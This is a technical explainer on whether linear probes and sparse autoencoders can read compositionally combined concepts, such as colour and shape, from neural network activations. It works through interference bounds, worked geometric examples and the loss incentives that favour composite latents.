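# Do linear probes and sparse autoencoders recover compositionally combined concepts in neural networks?

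## What the tools do, and what it means to recover a combined concept

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for the input or for each word of it. In a language model, this vector typically has between a few hundred and several thousand entries. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the input, or concepts, those numbers represent, such as "red", "circle" or "written in French". Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two standard tools for reading concepts out of activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with labels to detect one concept. An SAE is a small separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set.

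Most inputs contain many concepts at once, and the possible combinations outnumber the examples in any data set. Ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) starts from the fact that a model trains on only a tiny fraction of the combinations it may later be given. Researchers also fit probes and sparse autoencoders on only a tiny fraction of the combinations. A probe for "red" fitted on circles and squares is not much use if it misses red triangles.

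The worry about combined concepts is older than either tool. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They concluded that mental representations have reusable parts, and that the neural networks of the time, taken as models of the mind, gave no reason to expect such parts. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed using linear classifiers to measure the layers of a deep network. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, to language models. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separated two ideas that researchers had often conflated. Composition means describing an object through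 independent parts, such as a colour and a shape. Superposition means packing more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Olah argued that the two compete for capacity, because m on-off units can hold only m features that combine freely, but far more items if the items never occur together.

### Activations as sums of directions

Suppose a network looks at pictures of coloured shapes, and that at some layer each colour and each shape has its own fixed direction. The activation for a red circle is then the "red" direction plus the "circle" direction. In general

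h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where h is the activation, zᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and aᵢ is its direction. This is linear representation. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that linear directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak one, that they describe some. The weak one has a good deal of support. Against the strong one there are known counterexamples, and the survey treats linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

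Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each concept two vectors: a representation vector a, which the network adds to the activation, and a probe vector b, whose dot product with the activation should return z. The two vectors need not point the same way. For example, suppose "red" is (1, 0) and "circle" is (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. For a red circle, a probe along the red direction would give 1.6 because it also picks up some of the circle. The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 because it is perpendicular to "circle".

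If a third concept, "striped", has a third direction in the same plane, the layer is in superposition, because it represents three concepts in two dimensions. A clean probe for "red" would have to be perpendicular to both "circle" and "striped", which is impossible in a plane, so the probe's output also depends on at least one of them. Garg and colleagues call this unwanted contribution interference. Interference is why linear accessibility (a single weighted sum returns the concept's value) is a stronger property than linear representation.

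### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for "red", a researcher runs a few thousand pictures through the network, saves each picture's activation vector h at one layer, and labels the picture 1 if the object is red and 0 if not. The probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where w has one weight per entry of h and b is a bias. A logistic function turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels, but does not change the network. The probe classifies a new picture as red when s is above zero.

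Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, so the error fell because the network gradually rearranges the information so that a weighted sum can more easily separate the classes.

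A low probe error does not always mean that the network has learned the concept. On a small network for handwritten digits, the same authors found that layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend routinely reporting a control task, in which the researcher trains a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the real probe's accuracy reflects the probe's capacity more than the concept.

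### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has no labels to work from. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies a rule that sets most of the results to zero, which leaves a sparse code z. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a learned unit with its own direction. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength by its direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

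z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre,

and train it to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets the price. The largest SAE in that work had 16 million latents and trained on activations from GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Three sparsity rules recur in the literature:

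- ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to keep most latents off.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the value becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU sparse autoencoder and trained it with a penalty on the number of active latents. They describe a tradeoff in which, for a given method and dictionary size, greater sparsity usually means less faithful reconstruction.

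In the ideal case, a red circle activates two latents, one for "red" and one for "circle", and the decoder adds their directions. But the loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, not whether latents match individual concepts. A composite latent for "red circle" as a whole would reconstruct the same activation with one active latent instead of two. Researchers can tell which kind of latent they have only after training, by examining the inputs that activate it.

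Older dictionary learning methods search for the best sparse code separately for each activation (per-sample inference), which Barez and colleagues say does not scale to modern language models. An SAE replaces this search with a single encoder, which is fixed for all inputs and fitted to the combinations in its training data.

### Four ways in which concepts combine

The simplest is joint presence, where the picture contains something red and something circular. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call a set of concept vectors compositional if the vector for a combination, such as "red sphere", is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts, "red" and "sphere", with positive weights. They also point out that vectors can detect each concept perfectly and still fail this condition. For example, if red and blue are at +1 and −1 on one axis, and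 circle and square are at +1 and −1 on another, the vector (1, 0.9) scores both red objects above both blue ones, and (−1, 0.9) does the reverse, so each detects its colour perfectly. But adding these two colour vectors to explain an activation would give (0, 1.8), which detects circles.

Binding specifies which property belongs to which object. A picture with a red circle and a blue square contains the same four concepts as one with a blue circle and a red square. If the activation is a plain sum of concept directions, both pictures produce the same activation, and no tool can tell them apart from it. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this ambiguity with a red apple and a green pear. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe ways a network might preserve the difference. For example, it could multiply one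 object's vector by a matrix A and the other's by a matrix B before adding them. This preserves the binding but gives "red" two directions, one for each position, which an SAE would probably represent as two unrelated latents.

Some combinations are logical functions of the parts. Negation is easy for a probe, at least where "red" is already readable, because flipping the signs of the weights and the bias makes the probe detect "not red". Exclusive-or is harder. In Olah's example, a detector should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. If the layer has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, the weights for black and circle must add up to more than the threshold, and so must those for white and triangle. The weights for black and triangle must add up to less than the threshold, and so must those for white and circle. No weights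 can meet all four conditions, because the first two sums have the same combined total as the last two. If the layer instead has one unit for each colour-shape pair, the detector can add the units for black circles and white triangles.

Some phrases have meanings that do not come from their parts. A hot dog, for example, is not a dog and need not be hot. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast a grammar, whose rules carry over from sentence to sentence, with a phrase book, whose entries can each be learned without the rest. They grant that vocabulary is like the phrase book, and "hot dog" behaves like vocabulary. An SAE should therefore ideally have a single latent for "hot dog", but if it has a single latent for "red circle" and none for "red" or "circle", it has missed the parts.

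### Four senses of "recover"

A paper that reports that a tool "recovers" a concept may mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, recovering a concept means being able to decode it, which is what a probe's accuracy measures. Olah shows that a probe can do this even when the layer has no feature for the concept. In a layer with one unit for each colour-shape pair, a probe for "red" works perfectly because it can add up the units for red circle, red square and red triangle.

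A stricter standard is that a single unit isolates the concept. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of one concept. Gao and colleagues tested for this with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitting a tiny probe to each latent separately and keeping the best one for each task. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the AUC of a single latent, which requires no fitted classifier. It is the probability that the latent is more active on a random example with the concept than on a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pair-coded layer does badly by this standard because its "red circle" unit is inactive on red squares, and no other unit responds to all red shapes.

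The names people give to latents are weaker evidence than such scores. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that responded to a combination, becoming active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" names only one part of that combination, but it got a high interpretability score because it covered every case where the feature was active, along with a great many where it was not.

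In the third sense, the readout still works on combinations that never occurred in the data used to fit it. In the fourth, the network itself uses the information that the tool reads out. A network that only has to name shapes may still represent colour in its activations. A probe will then find "red", perhaps in a single unit and for every shape, even though no later computation depends on it. A network could also use a colour that a linear probe fails to find. Olah describes a dense code in which four units represent every coloured shape by patterns of activity. A linear probe cannot pick out most colours from this code, but a later layer with a non-linearity can.

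Testing for use requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activation,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. In activation patching, the researcher copies the part of the activation along that direction from a picture with the concept into the run for a picture without it, and looks at whether the output follows. Barez and colleagues warn that a null result from amnesic probing is hard to read, since the network may have the same information by another route.

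A vector that works well as a probe can also work poorly for intervention, which Wattenberg and Viégas call a predict/control discrepancy. The vector (1, −0.75) from the earlier example measures "red" without error, but adding it to an activation adds about 1.56 units of "red" and removes about 0.94 units of "circle".

### Testing on withheld combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle familiar parts in new combinations. To test a tool for this ability, a researcher lays out the combinations as a grid, fits the tool on some cells and tests it on the others. Every individual value, such as "triangle", has to appear somewhere in the fitting data. Otherwise the tool might fail only because it had no examples of triangles.

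A grid of four cells shows how the test separates cases that ordinary accuracy does not. A probe for red is fitted to red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then tested on the withheld red triangle. In both networks described here, the probe classifies the fitting data perfectly. The first network has one unit for each colour and each shape. Logistic training tends towards the weights that separate the classes by the widest margin, which here are +1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for both shapes. The red triangle scores +1, so the probe classifies it correctly. The second network has one unit for each colour-shape pair. Its red-triangle unit is inactive throughout the fitting data, so training never changes that unit's weight. If the weight started at zero, the red triangle's score is just the bias, which is negative because two of the three kinds of object in the fitting data are not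 red. The probe therefore classifies the red triangle as "not red".

The choice of concept combinations also matters. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use three concepts, two of which are active at a time. They fit the probe on the first concept with the second and the second with the third, then test it on the first with the third. For example, a probe for "red" is fitted on red circles and striped circles, then tested on a red striped object. They are concerned that the probe will track whatever goes along with the target concept instead of the concept itself. Even if "red" has its own unit, the widest-margin weights are +1 for red and −1 for striped, because in these data the absence of stripes is as good a sign of red as red is. The red striped object therefore scores exactly zero. The problem is in the fitting data, which gave the probe no way to distinguish "red" from "not striped", and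 not in the network.

Published tests differ widely in which combinations they withhold. Uselis and colleagues list designs that only require each value to appear once, and one that draws a random 70% of all combinations. The smallest design they analyse has one anchor combination plus one further example per concept, which differs from the anchor only in that concept. The fitting data with red circles, blue circles and blue triangles follow this design, with the blue circle as anchor. For ten two-valued concepts, the design would use 11 of the 1,024 combinations. Passing a test with the 70% design is much weaker evidence than passing one with this design. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts.

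The test also involves two learners, the network and the readout fitted to its activations, which may have been trained on different data. Uselis and colleagues distinguish them in their notation, where an encoder f produces the activations and a readout h_T depends on the training combinations T. If someone fits a probe to a finished vision model and withholds red triangles, only the probe is deprived of them. The model may have trained on thousands of red triangles and may identify them easily. The result is then evidence about the probe, and about whether the model represents "red" the same way across shapes, but not about how the model handles combinations it has never seen. Testing that requires withholding the combination from the model's own training, which is seldom possible with a large model whose data are not public. Synthetic data avoid this problem because they require no network.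 Barin-Pacela and colleagues generate activations directly as weighted sums of known directions, so any failure on an unseen combination comes from the tool, the data used to fit it, or the geometry of the sum.

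## Why a linear probe can fail on an unseen combination

Every active concept can interfere with a linear probe's score. This interference may be harmless or even helpful on combinations the probe was trained on, but it can change the probe's prediction on a new one. We know fairly precisely how large the interference can get and how many dimensions a layer needs to keep it small.

### The interference term

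Garg and colleagues write the activation as h = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the concept directions and z lists their strengths. The probe vector bᵢ for concept i then returns

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

If the probe is scaled so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the first term equals the strength of concept i. The remaining sum is the interference. Each product bᵢ·aⱼ measures how strongly the probe for concept i responds to concept j. These products are the same for every input, and only the set of active concepts changes.

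Whether a probe confuses its concept with others depends on the angles between the probe and the other concepts' directions, not on the angles among the concept directions themselves. Garg and colleagues show this by taking nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b*, and giving each concept the direction aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and the probe bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*. Any two concept directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own concept's direction. Yet bᵢ·aᵢ is about 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is about 0 for j ≠ i, so each probe still separates its concept from the others. The construction needs long vectors and is impossible if all of them have length close to 1, but it shows that two concept directions can be similar without a probe confusing the concepts.

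### How many dimensions a readout needs

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and represents m concepts, of which at most k are active on any input. With a nonlinear readout and a suitable A, d of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover all the strengths exactly, by a classical result from compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements). The decoder uses per-sample inference. For each activation, it picks the code with the smallest total absolute strength among all those that would produce that activation.

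Garg and colleagues require every linear probe to come within ε of its concept's true strength, for every combination of at most k active concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that for m concepts, a layer dimension d of order k² log m is enough, and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). The required dimension therefore grows nearly with the square of k, whereas for nonlinear recovery it grows only in proportion to k. In both cases it grows logarithmically with m, so even linear probes can read exponentially many concepts from a layer if few are active at once.

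The proof that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each entry of each direction is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and each probe points along its own concept's direction. With d of order k² log m / ε², the overlaps between different directions are very likely all smaller than ε/k. At most k overlaps contribute to any one score, so the interference stays below ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to rule out unusual choices of probe, such as the one in the construction above. Garg and colleagues look at the m-by-m table of all products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank cannot exceed d. By a theorem of Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of concepts contains a pair with interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem,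 which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large group of mutually connected points, implies that there are many such pairs. At least one probe must therefore respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other concepts, and at least k of these responses have the same sign. An input with exactly k of those same-sign concepts active moves the probe's score by more than ε, even though the probe's own concept is absent.

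The theorem guarantees only that some probe fails on some combination, not that a probe will fail on a particular withheld combination or on many combinations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

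These figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they indicate how the requirements scale, not where a real layer starts to fail. They also depend heavily on k. With 10 active concepts instead of 100, the same formulas give about 115 and 500 dimensions, so 4,096 is ample for both. The lower bound holds only for ε above √5·k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 in the 100-concept case. A probe that always returned 0 would meet that tolerance, since no strength exceeds 1 in size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the bound only for a k that grows no faster than log m. The upper bound is very loose at this scale. With the constants of the random construction and ε = 0.5, it requires about 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than one per concept.

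Most probes only have to classify inputs rather than return an accurate value. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) confirms that classification by a threshold can succeed where a readout with very small error is impossible, because the total interference only has to stay within the margin. But a threshold does not remove the near-quadratic growth in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for concepts that are either on or off, even when each probe only has to put every input on the correct side of its threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help. Neither operation reverses the order of two scores, so if the final output separates the inputs, the weighted sum already did.

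### A worked example with three concepts

Three concepts in a two-dimensional layer are few enough to work through by hand. Their directions are 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0),  a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Two concepts are active in each input, and their strengths vary uniformly between 0 and 1. The two coordinates of the activation are then

y₁ = z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2,  y₂ = (√3/2)(z₂ − z₃).

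The probe has to decide whether z₁ is above 0.5. It trains on inputs with concepts 1 and 2 active and on inputs with concepts 2 and 3 active, while the researcher withholds the pair of 1 and 3. (Both the split and the label are those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues.)

The rule y₁ + y₂/√3 > 0.5 classifies all the training data correctly. Substituting the formulas for y₁ and y₂ gives

y₁ + y₂/√3 = z₁ − z₃.

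When concepts 1 and 2 are active, z₃ is 0 and the score is z₁. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, the score is −z₃, which is never above 0.5, so the probe answers "no". This is correct because z₁ is 0. The weights (1, 1/√3) have a dot product of 0 with a₂ and −1 with a₃, so only concept 3 interferes. This interference causes no errors in training, because concept 3 occurs there only when concept 1 is absent.

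On the withheld pair, the score is still z₁ − z₃, but now the second term matters. If z₁ is 0.9 and z₃ is 0.6, the score is 0.3 and the probe misses a clear positive. The probe detects concept 1 only if z₁ exceeds z₃ by more than 0.5. In the square of possible strengths, that region is a triangle with an area of 1/8, while the true positives fill an area of 1/2. The probe therefore finds a quarter of the positives. It produces no false positives, so its accuracy is 1/2 + 1/8 = 62.5%, compared with 50% for a rule that always predicts a negative.

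More training data of the same kind would not help. Because the strengths vary continuously, only one straight line separates the positives from the negatives among inputs with concepts 1 and 2, and the probe already uses it. Adding inputs with a single active concept would not help either, since the probe classifies all of them correctly. Even training on the withheld pair would not produce a perfect linear probe, because the pair of 1 and 2 requires the boundary y₁ + y₂/√3 = 0.5 and the pair of 1 and 3 requires a different one, y₁ − y₂/√3 = 0.5. The compromise y₁ > 0.25 classifies 87.5% of each pair's inputs correctly.

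The activation nevertheless contains the answer. The readout

max(0, y₁ + |y₂|/√3)

returns z₁ exactly for all three pairs. The expression y₁ + |y₂|/√3 equals z₁ minus the smaller of z₂ and z₃. If concept 1 is active, one of the other two is at zero and nothing is subtracted. If concept 1 is inactive, the result is zero or negative and the maximum turns it into 0.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. The directions sum to zero, so adding an equal amount of all three colours leaves the activation unchanged. The strengths (0.9, 0, 0.6) and (1, 0.1, 0.7) produce the same activation, but only the first has at most two active colours. If all three may be active, no readout can always succeed, because a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation as a salmon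 with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). Shi and colleagues point out that three equally active concepts produce the same activation as an empty input, so no decoder can tell them apart.

Both the geometry and the training data contribute to the failure. In a three-dimensional layer with one dimension per concept, any score of the form z₁ − c·z₃ with c above −0.5 would fit the same training data. These scores include the correct probe, with c = 0, which training might or might not find. In the plane, only the score with c = 1 fits.

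The graded strengths also matter. If the concepts were either on or off, y₁ would be 0.5 when concept 1 was active and −1 when it was not, so the rule y₁ > 0.25 would be right for all three pairs. A probe trained on the first two pairs would still not learn this rule, because the withheld point lies exactly on the widest-margin boundary, like the red striped object in the earlier example.

### Which tasks carry over to new combinations

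Researchers fit linear readouts to functions of several concepts, such as whether two properties match, as well as to single concepts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, work out which functions can generalize to new combinations. Their theory covers kernel models, in which gradient descent fits a linear readout to a fixed representation, much as it fits a probe to a trained network. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

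If the layer has only one unit for each colour and one for each shape, a linear readout can only give each component a value and add the values, f₁(colour) + f₂(shape). If the layer also has units for colour-shape pairs, the readout can add a third value, f₁₂(colour, shape), and so fit any training labels. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that on a new input the model adds only the values for components and partial combinations that occurred in training. With two components, a new input is a new pair, so none of the pair values learned in training apply, and the readout gives only f₁(colour) + f₂(shape).

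This rules out exclusive-or, which no sum of colour and shape values can express, as in Olah's example. Suppose the correct output is +1 if an object is red or a circle but not both, and −1 otherwise. A sum fitted to a blue square (−1), a red square (+1) and a blue circle (+1) gives the withheld red circle 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 instead of −1. Units for colour-shape pairs would solve the task if every pair occurred in training, but here they only reduce the error. If an input has similarity 1 with itself, s with an input that shares one component and 0 with an input that shares none, the output for the red circle is 2s(1 + s)/(1 − 2s²). This is positive for every possible s above 0, although the correct output is −1.

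Two tasks about relations between items can look similar even though a model generalizes to new pairs in only one of them. In transitive ordering, a model learns that A ranks above B and B above C, and has to infer that A ranks above C. A sum can do this if each item contributes its rank when it comes first and minus its rank when it comes second, because the total is then positive when the first item ranks higher. In transitive equivalence, the items fall into two hidden groups, and the model has to infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. No sum can be right on all the new pairs, for the same reason that a sum fails at exclusive-or. Lippl and Stachenfeld conclude that their kernel models can solve transitive ordering but not transitive equivalence.

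With three components, a linear probe can succeed on unseen combinations in more cases. In one of their tasks, a context determines which of two features decides the answer. A sum of one value per component cannot express this rule. A sum of one value per context-feature pair can, if training shows every context with every feature value and withholds only some pairings of the two features. A pair's value is zero when its context makes the other feature decide the answer. However, the layer must already represent these pairs, and a layer with only one direction per component does not.

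A readout that can express the right rule may still learn a different one. Lippl and Stachenfeld first describe a "memorization leak". Gradient descent puts weight on everything that helps in training, including units that encode specific pairs, and the weight on those units doesn't help with a new pair. In one example, a model learns to add two hidden values between −4 and 4, but trains only on inputs in which at least one value is 0. If the representation gives each single component a salience (its share of the representation) of 0.4 and the pair 0.2, the readout returns two thirds of the correct sum on new inputs, or about 2.7 for 3 + 1. If four values that average zero, instead of just one value, appear in training with every partner, the fraction rises to about 89%. The leak also occurs when the readout only has to decode one component, as an ordinary concept probe does.

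The second problem is a shortcut bias. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicts two thirds of the training data. Models that relied on it got every withheld case wrong, while others got every one right. The outcome depended on how strongly the representation encoded context-feature pairs.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained whole networks on versions of these tasks that used handwritten digits and small photographs. Adding a value for each component and each familiar partial combination predicted the networks' responses well. The networks underestimated sums on new combinations, as the theory predicts, and did worse than chance on the hardest context task. With the largest training set for addition, however, performance depended on whether the new values lay inside the trained range, which the theory does not predict.

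The theory's main limit, when applied to a probe on a finished network, is its assumption about similarity. A trained network may have already computed "colour matches shape" in an earlier layer and represented the result along a separate direction. A linear probe can then read that result like any other concept, even on combinations absent from the probe's training data.

### How far the bounds apply to a real probe

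The lower bound of Garg and colleagues concerns the worst combination of active concepts, and a typical combination causes much less interference. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an overlap of around 1/64. If 100 active concepts all push a score the same way, the interference is about 100/64, or 1.6, which is more than a signal of 1. If their signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical interference is about 10/64, or 0.16. With k active concepts, interference grows with k in the worst case and √k in the typical case, so the required number of dimensions grows with k² and k respectively.

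*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) makes the second case rigorous. If the directions are random and the k active concepts, out of m, are chosen independently of them, a d of order k log m is enough for all the linear readouts to work with high probability. For a million concepts, 100 active and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for a 1% risk that any readout fails. That is still well above 4,096, but most of the requirement comes from needing all million readouts to work at once. For a single probe in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the same inequality bounds the chance of an error of 0.5 or more at about 1.2%.

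Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for on-off concepts detected by a thresholded linear readout. The readout can handle on the order of d/log m active concepts in the typical case, but only on the order of √d in the worst case. One of their illustrations has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with all overlaps equal in size and as small as possible. Their formula guarantees correct detection for every combination of up to three concepts, but in the combination of six that they plot, a single threshold still separates the active concepts from the inactive ones without error.

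Both results treat all concepts alike, but a network may represent some more distinctly than others. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which sufficiently important features get dimensions of their own, while less important ones share. In the three-concept example, concept 1 could likewise have its own axis, a₁ = (1, 0), while the others share the second axis, a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0, −1). Training a probe for concept 1 on the same two pairs then gives the rule y₁ > 0.5, which is also perfect on the withheld pair. The layer still has three concepts in two dimensions, but only concepts 2 and 3 interfere with each other, cancelling when both are active. Uselis and colleagues prove a theorem about perpendicular directions of this kind for vision models. A probe for one frequent, important concept may therefore do far better than suggested by any bound that requires every concept to be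 readable.

Exact sparsity is also an idealisation, since concepts may be slightly active as well as on or off. This also affects the nonlinear readout. In the original 120-degree example, if all three concepts are active, the readout underestimates z₁ by the smaller of z₂ and z₃, or returns 0 if that is larger than z₁, so the error is small when the third concept is faint and large when it is strong. Faint concepts usually matter little to a linear probe in a wide layer with random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a thousand concepts at a strength of 0.1 typically add interference of only about 0.05, although in the worst case they add as much as 100 concepts at full strength.

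This suggests that a single probe will usually be safe if the active concepts are unrelated to the geometry of the layer, but in a trained network they probably are related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. They argue that interference, usually treated as only a nuisance, can be useful for such data. Words that tend to occur together can have similar directions, which helps the network recover them. For example, interference between "Christmas" and "December" is useful in most texts, but a text about Christmas in July contains "Christmas" without "December".

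In the toy networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), concepts that seldom occurred together tended to share dimensions when the network had few of them. Shi and colleagues note that such concepts can even take opposite directions, because the resulting interference is rare in practice. The interference arises when the two concepts do occur together. If a combination withheld from the probe was common in the network's own training, that training favored representing the two concepts separately. If the combination was rare there too, training did little to separate them, and the probe may fail on it despite good average accuracy.

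## Whether sparse autoencoders are rewarded for parts or for combinations

A sparse autoencoder may learn separate latents for "red" and "circle" or a single latent for "red circle", depending largely on which dictionary gives a lower loss. That depends on the sparsity rule, the number of latents, and how the concepts vary together in the training data.

### What a red circle costs

Suppose a layer represents red, blue, circle and square as four perpendicular directions r, b, c and s, each of length 1. Every input has one colour and one shape, both at strength 1, so a red circle produces the activation r + c. The SAE has four latents, whose directions also have length 1, and for simplicity its decoder has no bias.

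If the latents stand for the parts, a red circle activates "red" and "circle" at strength 1 each. The reconstruction is exact, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, is 2. If the latents stand for the four combinations, a red circle activates a single latent with the direction (r + c)/√2. Its strength must be √2 to give r + c exactly, so the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. Combinations therefore have the lower loss for any L1 coefficient λ small enough that the SAE still uses its latents. A decoder bias does not change this order. If it equals the average activation, the penalties fall to √2 for the parts and 1 for the combinations. *Tree SAE* (2026) lists this as a known problem called feature composition, with a latent for "red triangle" as its example.

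A TopK rule does not penalize how strongly latents activate. With k = 2, the dictionary of parts and the dictionary of composites both reconstruct every input exactly, so their loss is the same. With k = 1, only the dictionary of composites can reconstruct every input exactly.

An SAE needs far fewer latents to represent parts than combinations when attributes have many values. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations from only 20 parts, and a third attribute with ten values raises the counts to 1,000 combinations and 30 parts. An SAE with 20 latents can reconstruct every coloured shape if each latent represents one colour or one shape, but only 20 of the 100 exactly if each latent represents one combination.

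Varied strengths also favour parts. Suppose the colour and the shape each have a strength drawn independently between 0 and 1, and one input is 0.9 red and 0.3 circle. The part latents still reconstruct it exactly. The "red circle" latent can only add equal amounts of both, so the closest it can get is 0.6 of each. On average it loses an eighth of the activation's squared length, and in the four-latent SAE the composites then have the lower loss only if λ is above about 0.4. But a larger SAE can have latents for "red", "circle" and "red circle" together. It can use the composite for the amount that the two strengths share and the stronger part for the rest, which lowers the average penalty from 1 to about 0.80. An L1 penalty therefore gives some reward for adding composites even when the strengths are independent.

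Now suppose blue squares were absent from the training data. A dictionary of parts can still reconstruct one by adding "blue" and "square". A dictionary of composites has latents only for the other three combinations, and the best non-negative mixture of them is half of "red square" plus half of "blue circle":

(r + s)/2 + (b + c)/2.

The remaining error, (b + s − r − c)/2, has a squared length of 1, which is half the activation's squared length of 2. Adding "blue circle" and "red square" and subtracting "red circle" would reconstruct b + s exactly, but an SAE's latents cannot have negative strengths.

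An SAE has one fixed encoder, so it may not produce even this best mixture. For example, an encoder can fit the three training combinations perfectly by taking the dot product of the activation with each latent's direction, doubling it, subtracting √2 and setting negative results to zero. For a blue square, all three latents are then zero, so the SAE reconstructs nothing.

A larger grid can make the problem harder to detect from reconstruction error. If only the blue square is missing from a ten-by-ten grid, the nine other blue composites and nine other square composites can be combined to approximate it. The best mixture has an error of only 10% of the input's squared length, but it needs 18 active latents for an input with two concepts. A low reconstruction error on a new combination therefore does not prove that the dictionary contains the parts.

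### An early argument and a two-dimensional test

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued against the L1 penalty using an example with three concepts, two common and one rare. An SAE with three latents may use one for each common concept alone and the third for the two together, because this lowers total activation whenever they co-occur. That leaves no latent for the rare concept. A wider SAE may not help, since it may use the extra latents for more combinations. Researchers had already found that wider SAEs trained on language models had more latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical prose, and Till suggested that these could be combinations of "the" with a topic.

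Later in 2024, researchers tested the argument on a tiny network with a two-dimensional hidden layer. There were two sets of two concepts, like the colours and shapes above, and every input contained one concept from each set. The network put the two concepts of each set at opposite ends of an axis. The two axes were perpendicular, so the four combinations lay along the diagonals. The researchers trained SAEs on the hidden layer. When the two concepts in each input had equal strengths, most latents pointed along the diagonals, and only one of the five SAEs shown had found any of the original concepts. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs found the diagonals even more cleanly.

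One reader replied that this might count as a success, because infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes span the same plane and the SAE's training data don't show which pair the experimenters chose. The objection is right when the strengths are equal, because every activation then lies exactly on a diagonal, and the data would look the same if the four combinations were the real concepts. One of the experimenters conceded this.

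The objection is weaker when the strengths are independent. The activations then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes, so the data contain some information about those axes. The L1 penalty is still slightly lower using the square's diagonals, averaging about 0.94 per input compared with 1 using the original axes.

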